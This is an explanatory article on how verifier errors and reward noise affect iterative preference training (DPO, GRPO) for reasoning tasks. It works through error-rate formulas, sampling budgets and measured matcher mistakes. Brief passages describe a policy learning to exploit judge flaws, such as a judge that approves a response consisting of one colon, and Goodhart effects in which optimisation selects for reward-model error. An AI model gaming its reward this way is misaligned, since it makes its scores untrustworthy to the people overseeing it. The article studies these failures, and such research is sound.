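# Verifier errors and reward noise in iterative preference training for reasoning tasks

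## How a model is trained on preferences between its own solutions

Given a question, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, which researchers call the policy. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then adjust it in a second phase, post-training, to make useful responses more likely. For mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, they can have the model attempt each problem several times, mark the attempts automatically, and train it on comparisons between passing and failing attempts. They then repeat the procedure with the updated model.

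The method is cheap because nobody has to write solutions or compare them by hand. It relies on a verifier to mark the solutions. The verifier may be an answer matcher, which compares the final answer with a stored one; a test suite, which runs a generated program; or a second language model that acts as a judge. All of these make mistakes, and a mistake can put a preference for the wrong response into the training data.

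### One round of training

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) developed the method for reasoning in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Similar methods had already helped models follow general instructions but had hardly improved their mathematics. Many of their problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The stored answer, her total for the two months, is 72.

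A round begins with the policy sampling N responses to the problem, where N is the sampling budget. The responses differ because sampling is random. Suppose N is 8. Five responses halve 48 to get 24, add that to 48, and answer 72. Two stop after working out the figure for May and answer 24. One doubles 48 instead of halving it and answers 144. The verifier compares each final answer with 72, passing five responses and failing three.

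The next step is to form preference pairs, each with a winner that training should make more likely and a loser that it should make less likely. Here the winner comes from the five passing responses and the loser from the three failing ones, so there are fifteen possible pairs. Procedures differ in how many of these they use. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew one passing and one failing response at random, and found that averaging over every possible pair made no substantial difference. Training then adjusts the model's parameters using pairs from thousands of problems, and the updated model generates new responses to the problems to start the next round.

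If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, the problem drops out of the round because a pair needs both a winner and a loser. This happens often. In one of the training runs that Lanchantin and colleagues describe, roughly half of the maths problems in each batch dropped out. The number of pairs also changes as the policy improves. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers to many of the questions.

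### The loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from an older two-step method. Developers first train a reward model on human comparisons to give each response a numerical score. They then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. A constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away.

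This second step has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a term that is the same for every response to the prompt

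Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it. Any policy thus implies a reward, and no separate reward model is necessary. The shared term is very hard to compute, but it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. The subtraction is all that DPO needs, because it assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a winner w beats a loser l is σ(r(w) − r(l)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For one pair the loss is

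L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) )

The first term inside the brackets is the implicit reward of the winner. It is positive if the winner has become more likely since the reference model was frozen, and negative if less likely. The second term is the implicit reward of the loser. Their difference is the margin, and the outer function, −log σ, turns a large positive margin into a loss near zero. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets it move further away.

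At the start of a round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some steps, the log-probability of a response ending in 72 has risen by 5 and that of a response ending in 24 has fallen by 5. The implicit rewards are now 0.5 and −0.5, the margin is 1, and the loss is about 0.31.

How hard a pair pushes on the parameters depends on the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the training step is proportional to

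β · σ( r(l) − r(w) ) · ( ∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l) )

The last bracket raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The factor σ(r(l) − r(w)) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 at the start of the round, about 0.27 when the margin r(w) − r(l) reaches 1, and about 0.73 when the margin is −1. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

With correct labels, the weight concentrates training on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. But a mislabelled pair can also keep a heavy weight, because the policy ranks its two solutions correctly and so disagrees with the label. For example, if hundreds of other pairs teach the policy to halve when a problem calls for halving, a pair that wrongly favours the answer 144 keeps a negative margin, and so a heavy weight, until the end of the round. Several of the losses that correct for noise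 change this weighting.

The reference model also changes between rounds. Pang and colleagues set it to the model that had generated the round's responses, and the experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) do the same. A practical reason for updating it is that when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during continuous training on maths, response lengths collapsed and the score on held-out problems fell with them. But the reset also means that β limits the policy's drift only within a round. No term in the loss penalises distance from the original model, and whatever the policy learned from wrong pairs in the first round is carried into the reference model for the second.

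### The added log-likelihood term

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training shows this drift in a training run of a small open model. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse.

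Pang and colleagues saw the winners' log-probability fall on GSM8K, and added a second term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(w) / |w|

The new term is the ordinary log-likelihood loss of supervised training. It rewards the policy for giving the winner a high probability, regardless of the loser's probability. Dividing by the winner's length, |w|, stops long responses from dominating, and λ balances the two parts. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1. After one round of training on the same pairs, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% with the combined loss and 61.8% with plain DPO.

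For GSM8K, they started from Llama-2-70B-chat, a model Meta released in 2023, and used only the roughly 7,500 training problems. The policy generated 30 responses to each problem, and a program marked a response as passing if its final answer exactly matched the stored one. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the passing responses, so that even a problem the policy never solved had a winner. They formed 10 pairs per problem and discarded problems without a wrong response and texts that were too long, which left between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs per round. In the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, from 0.8 to 1.3 to try to still get enough wrong ones. Over the four rounds, the model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

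The way this recipe forms pairs can repeat a single verifier error many times. The program goes down the lists of passing and failing responses in parallel, returning to the top of a list when it reaches the end. If the verifier wrongly accepts one response out of 30 and rejects the rest, the list of winners holds only that response and the human solution, so the mistake is the winner in five of the ten pairs. ARC has no human-written reasoning to add, so a lone mistake there would be the winner in all twenty pairs formed for the question.

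The second detail is the log-likelihood term, which trains the policy to reproduce an incorrect winner outright. Plain DPO only raises that winner's likelihood relative to a loser's, with a weight that shrinks as the margin between them grows, whereas the log-likelihood term has no such weight.

Whether the term is necessary seems to depend on the set-up. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on more frequently refreshed samples and saw no benefit from it, which they thought was because their winners' probabilities did not fall much in the first place. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which trains a model to reason about audio, still includes the term, with a weight of 1, and credits Pang and colleagues.

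### What counts as an error

The verifier's false-positive rate, ε, is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, and its false-negative rate, δ, is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The share of accepted responses that are incorrect depends on both rates and on α, the policy's chance of producing a correct response.

False negatives often come from notation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a program comparing strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In the clips problem, "seventy-two" might fail for the same reason. A poorly written matcher can also produce false positives. If it searches the whole response for the number 72, it will accept a response that reaches 72, adds May's clips a second time and answers 96.

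It also matters whether a verifier's errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among responses that are equally right or wrong, it does not depend on the problem or the content of the response. A false positive is exploitable if some feature of the response triggers it and the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, some judging models will approve a response that consists of a single colon. A policy that happens to produce such a response can learn to repeat it, but it cannot learn to trigger random errors.

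All these definitions depend on what "correct" means. Researchers use the word to mean either that the final answer is right or that the reasoning is sound as well. Suppose a response to the clips problem mistakenly takes 48 as the figure for May, halves it to get 24 for April, and adds the two to get 72. The verifier passes the response because 72 is the right answer. This is a false positive only if a correct response also needs sound reasoning.

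The measured error rate depends heavily on this choice. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and produced no false positives. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis*, were concerned about lucky guesses, which are right answers that rest on broken logic, and had human experts re-mark maths responses that a verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of them wrong on the easiest group of problems and 49% on the hardest. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, marked only 6.7% and 12.6% wrong in the same two groups. The MATH-500 test and the expert review used different responses, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the experts' stricter standard is the most likely reason for most of the gap. The low figures from Qwen2.5-72B also suggest that an audit by a language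 model can miss many errors that a person would catch.

The problem is easy to see with multiple-choice questions, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have added a good deal of noise to their ARC pairs. Accuracy on ARC still rose, and they conclude that the method seems robust to the noise. That is a fair conclusion about final answers, but the ARC test, like the labels used to build the pairs, checks only final answers, so the rise is little evidence of whether the reasoning became sounder.

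### The four kinds of pair

A pair contains two responses, and the verifier can mislabel either one, both or neither, which gives four cases. The examples again use the clips problem, with a faulty verifier that accepts the wrong answer 96 and rejects the correct answer "seventy-two".

| Winner | Loser | Mistakes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | None | 72 beats 24 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | One false positive | 96 beats 24 |
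| Correct | Correct | One false negative | 72 beats "seventy-two" |
| Incorrect | Correct | One false positive and one false negative | 96 beats "seventy-two" |

The first row is the kind of pair the method intends. When both responses are incorrect, training makes one wrong solution more likely and another less likely. This doesn't directly lower the probability of a correct solution, but it may do so indirectly, and the log-likelihood term makes the damage worse. Such pairs can also come from problems that should have been dropped. If the policy gets Natalia's total wrong in all eight attempts and the verifier passes one of them, the problem still yields a pair, even though the attempts offer no contrast between correct and incorrect solutions.

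When the verifier wrongly rejects a correct response and it is paired with another correct one, training lowers the probability of a good solution. The policy can learn only from the differences between the two responses, and if the verifier failed to parse the notation, those differences are mostly in how the solution is written. Learning them can be harmless or even useful, but it is less so when the rejected response used a valid method that the verifier couldn't process.

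Only the last row is a true reversal, in which training favours a wrong solution over a right one. This requires the verifier to accept a wrong solution and reject a right one on the same problem, and the pairing step to then pair the two. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer can't produce a reversed pair, however many right answers it rejects. The share of reversed pairs, q, can therefore be very small even when the verifier errs often. Experiments that simulate noise by swapping winner and loser in finished pairs turn sound pairs into reversed ones, the kind a real verifier is least likely to produce.

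### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the evidence on verifier errors comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Like preference training, RLVR samples several responses to each problem and has a verifier mark them, but it uses the marks directly as rewards of 1 or 0 and updates the policy continuously on fresh samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm commonly used for RLVR. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the clips example, where five of eight responses pass, each passing response has an advantage of about 0.77 and each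 failing response one of about −1.29. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, while PPO, an older algorithm, needed a second model to estimate one.

Comparing a response with its group amounts to comparing it with the responses that got the opposite mark. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the GRPO gradient is a positively weighted average of the same winner-minus-loser terms that make up the DPO gradient, provided that rewards are 1 or 0 and GRPO is used without the clipping that limits large updates. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO as a contrast over all pairs of a passing and a failing response in the group. In a group of two with one pass and one fail, the advantages are 1 and −1. If every response in a group gets the same mark, the group gives GRPO no gradient and DPO no pair.

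GRPO and DPO weight pairs of responses differently. In GRPO, every pair in a group counts equally, and the group counts most when half of its responses pass. In DPO, a pair's weight depends on how the policy currently ranks the two responses, so a mislabelled pair counts more when the policy ranks them in the opposite order to the label. Iterative DPO also trains on each batch of labelled responses for much longer than GRPO does before replacing it. A verifier error should still push both methods in the same direction, but the size of its effect in a GRPO experiment is only a rough guide to its size in DPO.

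With a reasonably good verifier, DPO and GRPO reach similar accuracy if the model that generates DPO's training responses is refreshed during training. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a model that scored 47.4% on Math500, a set of competition problems. DPO on responses sampled once, before training, reached 53.7%. DPO reached 58.9% when the sampling model was refreshed every 100 steps and 58.7% when it was refreshed at every step, while GRPO reached 58.1%. These last three results are indistinguishable because the standard errors are more than one point.

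### Where the method is in use

At the largest laboratories, online reinforcement learning has taken over much of this work. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that Llama 3 went through six rounds of sampling, filtering and DPO in 2024, with no online reinforcement learning. The 2026 recipes they describe centre on reinforcement learning and distillation from specialist models. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to do something better.

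Iterative DPO is now used mainly where computing power is limited. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds on 8,000 maths problems, and their model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks. Other groups' models, trained from the same base using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scored between 43.7% and 48.7%. The DPO run fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, while one of the reinforcement learning runs used 32 for a day and a half. Tu and colleagues caution that DPO explores too little to keep improving over long training. Rao and colleagues still describe it as a widely adopted choice under tight budgets, and *LegalDrill* (2026) applies it to legal reasoning in small models.

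Some developers use both methods in sequence. Lambert gives the example of Liquid AI's LFM2, which was trained with DPO on partly fresh samples before a final stage of RLVR. Mistral used the opposite order for the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026), starting with GRPO and then applying a form of DPO that samples two new responses per prompt from the current policy. Mistral removes the reasoning from these responses before a reward model ranks them for conversational quality.

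## What probability theory says about which pairs are wrong

When a verifier's errors are random, Bayes' rule gives the share of winners and the share of losers on a prompt that are mislabeled, using only the policy's chance of success α, the verifier's false-positive rate ε, and its false-negative rate δ.

### Hard prompts and easy prompts

Take a verifier that accepts 5% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, and a hard prompt that the policy solves one time in ten. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 are correct, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are incorrect, and 45 of these pass. Winners come from the 135 passing responses, so a third of them are incorrect. The 865 failing responses include only 10 correct ones, so about 1.2% of losers are correct. In general,

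share of winners that are incorrect = (1 − α)ε / [ α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)ε ]

share of losers that are correct = αδ / [ αδ + (1 − α)(1 − ε) ]

With the same verifier, prompts of different difficulty give very different results:

| α | Responses that pass | Winners that are incorrect | Losers that are correct | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9% | 85% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 33% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
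| 0.5 | 47.5% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 0.6% | 49% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 89.2% | 0.1% | 91% | 0.1% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row, and only the mix of correct and incorrect responses changes. On a hard prompt, so many responses are incorrect that the small fraction the verifier wrongly accepts can outnumber the correct ones it accepts. With these error rates, a winner is more likely wrong than right once α falls below about 5%. On an easy prompt, a loser can be more likely right than wrong, because there are few incorrect responses to reject.

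The last column is the product of the two before it because, for a given prompt, whether the winner is correct is independent of whether the loser is. The product never gets much above 0.5% with this verifier, because prompts that produce many incorrect winners have few correct responses to reject, and vice versa. A worse verifier, with both error rates at 30%, would reverse 9% of the pairs on a prompt with α = 0.5.

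These figures depend on the error rates being the same for hard and easy prompts, which they often aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. With those two rates in the formula and ε still at 5%, about 5.4% of losers are correct at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, so the contrast between hard and easy prompts disappears for losers. It gets stronger for winners, with 47% now incorrect at α = 0.1 instead of 33%.

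The false-positive rate also varies with the model that writes the responses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured it for 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by running extra tests on programs that the original tests had accepted. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that, on the same problems, accepted programs from weaker models are more often wrong. The two results are compatible because a strong model makes few mistakes, but they are harder for a short test suite to catch. As a policy improves, its rising α therefore lowers the share of incorrect winners, while a rising ε raises it.

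### Why the sampling budget matters

N appears in neither formula, so for one fixed prompt and a pass/fail verifier, sampling more responses doesn't change the probability that the winner is correct. The verifier gives all passing responses the same mark, so a random choice among five of them is no more likely to be correct than the only passing response would be.

Iyengar proves this for the related problem of choosing one answer to submit. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that at least one of the N responses passes, multiplied by the share of passing responses that are correct, and only the first factor depends on N.

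A larger N changes which prompts enter the data. If each of N sampled responses passes with probability ρ, the prompt yields a pair with probability 1 − ρ^N − (1 − ρ)^N, since a pair needs at least one pass and one failure. A prompt whose responses rarely pass is usually excluded with two samples but often included with sixteen.

Suppose that 80% of prompts have α = 0.5 and 20% have α = 0.01, and that the verifier has ε = 0.05 and no false negatives. A winner is incorrect 4.8% of the time on the easier prompts and 83% of the time on the harder ones, whatever N is. If each prompt with a mixed result supplies one pair, the data look like this:

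| N | Easier prompts that yield a pair | Harder prompts that yield a pair | Winners that are incorrect, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 99% | 39% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 100% | 63% | 15.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 20.4% |

For 1,000 prompts, raising N from 2 to 16 increases the number of pairs with a correct winner from about 384 to 783, and the number with an incorrect winner from about 38 to 142. Most of the added pairs with a correct winner appear by N = 8. Between N = 8 and N = 16, the dataset gains 54 pairs, and about 40 of them have an incorrect winner.

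Real problem sets can be this uneven. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time on average on a sample of 128 competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Stroebl and colleagues sampled programs for HumanEval problems until one passed the tests. The share of false positives grew as they allowed more attempts. They attribute this to differences in difficulty. The model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the harder problems that remain, an incorrect program is more likely to be the first to pass. The share rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference. They studied answers chosen at test time, but suggest that the same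 errors enter training data when developers filter samples with a verifier.

False negatives create a similar problem on easy prompts. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a prompt with α = 0.99 yields a pair 19% of the time at N = 2 and 84% of the time at N = 16, and 91% of the losers are correct. A large N therefore also adds pairs from prompts that the policy has already mastered, and most of these pairs train it against correct solutions.

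### Prompts that pass only after many attempts

Rao and colleagues formalize the argument about hard prompts. They consider "marginal prompts", where the first N − 1 responses fail and the Nth passes. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the expected probability that the passing response is incorrect rises strictly with N.

This analysis assumes that ε is the same for every prompt, that the verifier has no false negatives, and that the unknown α has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The probability that the first pass comes on sample N is ρ(1 − ρ)^(N−1), where ρ = α + (1 − α)ε. As α grows, a late first pass becomes less likely relative to an earlier one, so a later first pass is evidence for a lower α. The share of incorrect winners is higher when α is lower, so a later first pass also means a higher risk that the winner is wrong.

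Under these assumptions, the expected risk works out to a simple expression:

expected probability that the winner is incorrect = Nε / (1 + Nε)

With ε = 0.05, the risk is 9% if the first pass comes at the second attempt, 44% at the sixteenth and 76% at the sixty-fourth. Rao and colleagues also give a rougher calculation, which treats the observed pass rate of 1/N as the true pass rate and solves for α. This gives an α of zero, and so a risk of 100%, from the twentieth attempt on. The full calculation gives a risk of 50% at the twentieth attempt.

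The risk tends to 1 as N grows without limit, so Rao and colleagues conclude that the marginal gain "consists almost entirely of spurious solutions". This is true of the last prompts to enter, but very few prompts enter that late. If difficulty is spread evenly, as their proof assumes, about 17% of prompts first pass at the second attempt, 0.3% at the sixteenth, and one in 25,000 at the sixty-fourth.

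The share of incorrect winners in the whole dataset therefore stays bounded, and as N grows it approaches the average of the prompts' individual shares. With evenly spread difficulty and ε = 0.05, it is 9.1% at N = 2 and rises to only 11.3% in the limit. In the two-group example it more than doubled, because a fifth of the prompts were nearly impossible. The proposition gives the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how many prompts the policy almost never solves.

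The trend in the proposition can reverse if ε varies between prompts. Suppose half the prompts are yes-or-no questions that the policy can only guess, so it passes half the time without ever reasoning correctly. On the other half it reasons correctly one time in ten, and the verifier makes no mistakes. Among prompts that first pass at the second attempt, 74% of the winners are lucky guesses. Among those that first pass at the sixteenth, fewer than 0.1% are, because nearly all the guessable questions have passed by then. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are easier to pass by chance, and say they omit such differences to isolate the effect of N. Their human audit found that late winners were more often wrong, which suggests that the predicted trend did hold for their maths problems.

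Leaving out false negatives does less harm to the result. A constant δ leaves the trend intact as long as correct responses pass more often than incorrect ones, but a δ that varies between prompts is more of a problem. If the verifier can't parse the usual way of writing an answer, an easy prompt may also get its first passing response only on the sixteenth attempt. The winner and most of the losers are then probably correct.

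### How far the policy has to move

Rao and colleagues' second argument against large budgets applies even if the verifier is perfect. They argue that a solution that appears only after many attempts forces the policy to change a lot. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old one, which is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed.

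Suppose training should raise the success rate on a prompt from α to a target η. Sort all possible responses into correct and incorrect. Merging responses into groups can only hide differences between two distributions, never create them, so the divergence between the policies is at least the divergence between the two success rates:

KL(new, old) ≥ η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log( (1 − η)/(1 − α) )

For a prompt that first passes at attempt N, Rao and colleagues estimate α as 1/N. The right-hand side then becomes roughly η log N − H(η), where H(η) depends only on the target (Proposition 3.2). With a target of 90% and natural logarithms, the minimum is 0.37 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 2.18 if it solves the prompt one time in sixteen, and 3.42 if one time in sixty-four. They find the same logarithmic growth when they allow for uncertainty about α.

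The inequality contains α and η but not the budget N, which serves only to estimate how hard the prompt is. Any method that raises the success rate on that prompt from one in sixteen to 90% must change the policy by at least 2.18, whether the winner came from the sixteenth sample, a textbook or a teacher model. This includes Rao and colleagues' alternative, in which the policy samples two responses and, if both fail, writes a corrected solution while seeing the stored answer. A small budget without such a correction avoids this change only by leaving out the hard prompt, so the policy doesn't learn it.

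The sixteenth response is also not unusual in itself. The samples are independent, so a correct response on the sixteenth attempt is no different, on average, from a correct response on the first. Rao and colleagues describe such winners as outliers from the tail of the policy's distribution, but correct responses as a group are rare on this prompt, whichever attempt produces them.

The source of the winner can still affect how much the policy changes beyond the minimum needed. The smallest possible change makes all correct responses more likely by the same factor. Training on a solution in a style the policy would hardly ever use could require a much larger change. This is a reason to prefer winners that the policy sampled itself, however many attempts they took.

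### Taking the highest of many scores

When a reward model replaces the pass/fail verifier, the number of sampled responses, N, matters even for a single prompt. The highest-scoring response usually becomes the winner, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As N grows, the winner is likely to be both better and more overrated.

Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring of two responses is on average 0.40 standard deviations better than a typical response, and its noise is also 0.40 above average. With sixteen responses, both figures are 1.25. Without noise, the winners would be 0.56 and 1.77 better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions,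 that selection raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

In this model, a larger N still improves the winner. It also makes the order of the pair more reliable if the loser is the lowest-scoring response. Noise puts the pair in the wrong order 25% of the time with two samples, but only a little over 1% of the time with sixteen, because the highest- and lowest-scoring responses are then much further apart. Independent normal noise therefore can't explain why true quality sometimes falls under heavy optimisation, as it did in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

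For real scorers, accuracy at the very top of their range is what counts. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the chance that the top-scoring response is correct approaches the share of correct responses among those with the highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share of correct responses among all those a pass/fail check would accept. Both cases occur with Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Choosing by its score gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time on the competition problems of MATH-500, compared with about 81% for language-model judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, choosing by its score was correct about 43% of the time, worse than accepting the answers a single judge approved (46–49%).

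### Heavy-tailed and dependent noise

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which makes extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution. If the noise is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score almost always means an extreme error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, this average falls back to that of an unselected response. If the noise's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. Raising N has a similar effect to raising the threshold, so with heavy-tailed noise a large N can select almost entirely for noise.

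An overall correlation between score and quality won't reveal this. The correlation is 0.71 in the normal example, and it would be the same if the noise were heavy-tailed with the same variance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that whether heavily optimising a proxy is useful, useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal.

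Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, are more optimistic about choosing the best of N. They describe the tail by a number θ, which is 2 for normal-like tails and below 1 for heavy ones, and show that the expected top score grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). This growth is slow even for heavy tails. For large N, squaring N multiplies the bound by about 1.4 if θ is 2 and by about 4 if θ is 0.5. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original policy stays close to zero, so a KL penalty offers little protection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the best of N avoids the severe form of this failure. But their bound limits only the size of the score, and even a modest score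 can be mostly noise.

It is unclear how often reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two, whose scores on 16,000 ordinary responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. For one model, the result on sequences of random tokens was less clear. Kwa and colleagues think light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

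If noise depends on quality, selecting responses by score can lower their average quality even without heavy tails. Suppose a reward model overrates long solutions, and long solutions tend to be worse. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.8, then each extra point of score predicts a third of a point less quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of N responses then lowers average quality, and a larger N lowers it further. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that this can't happen with normal distributions as long as quality varies more than noise.

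### Noise in the comparisons

Noise can also enter one step earlier, in the comparisons that a reward model learns from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the original may not exceed K. They assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that

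gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further than the data can support brings no further gain, so K should grow only as fast as log M.

The same limit applies when the comparisons are noisy. Aouad and colleagues assume each label follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the worse response sometimes wins. They show that a suitable set of comparisons still achieves a gain of the same order as the limit, but with a smaller constant. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses, compares each with every other, and ranks them by the share of comparisons they win. Each response is in enough comparisons for the wrong labels to average out.

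They tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and small models trained on up to 300,000 of its preferences. Adding Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable reward still grew roughly with √(log M), although the fit was looser than without noise and plain log M fitted about as well.

Adding more pairs averages out Bradley–Terry noise but not a verifier's errors. Bradley–Terry labels are independent, so a response that wins one comparison by luck will probably lose the next. A verifier marks each response once, so a false positive wins every comparison it enters. The proof also requires that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, but in iterative training each round's responses come from a policy trained on earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

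## Measured error rates of the checkers

The share of wrong pairs depends on the error rates ε and δ, which researchers estimate by having people or a stronger model re-mark a fixed set of responses and comparing the new marks with the checker's. Each type of checker has clear tendencies, but Gupta and Joshi, who collect many such audits, conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it compares and who built it than on its type.

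### Answer matchers

When matchers make errors, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers on problems from four maths training sets. GPT-4o provided the reference labels by judging whether each response's final answer agreed with the stored one, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. On responses from a strong reasoning model, about 99% or more of the answers each matcher accepted were correct. But the matchers rejected 5% to 22% of the correct maths answers, and 42% to 65% of the correct answers to general science questions.

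In one of the rejected cases, the correct answer is an angle, stored as π/4, and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. The matcher compares only the two expressions, without the question, and did not convert degrees to radians.

The 99% figure is the share of accepted answers that are correct, not 1 − ε. The published figures imply that one matcher accepted roughly 2% of the wrong answers on the hardest of the four maths sets.

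In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejections. They sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 maths problems, and a matcher rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required format. Two language models then re-marked the rejected responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the answers, as when the stored answer was "any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Differences in formatting and notation came next, such as (−∞, −5) against k < −5.

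The 38.5% in *TinyV* is the share of rejected responses that were correct, although the abstract presents it as a share of all responses. There were about a million responses in total, so if the matcher accepted nearly all those outside this rejected group, it rejected only about 10% of the correct ones, close to the 10.4% measured on MATH-500. The 38.5% figure is more useful for preference training because losers come from the rejected responses. It only approximates the share of losers that are correct, since a problem with four rejections yields no pair.

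*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat lower figure, measured during training. A small judging model reviewed a random sample of a matcher's rejections and overturned 23% of them in one run and 27% in another.

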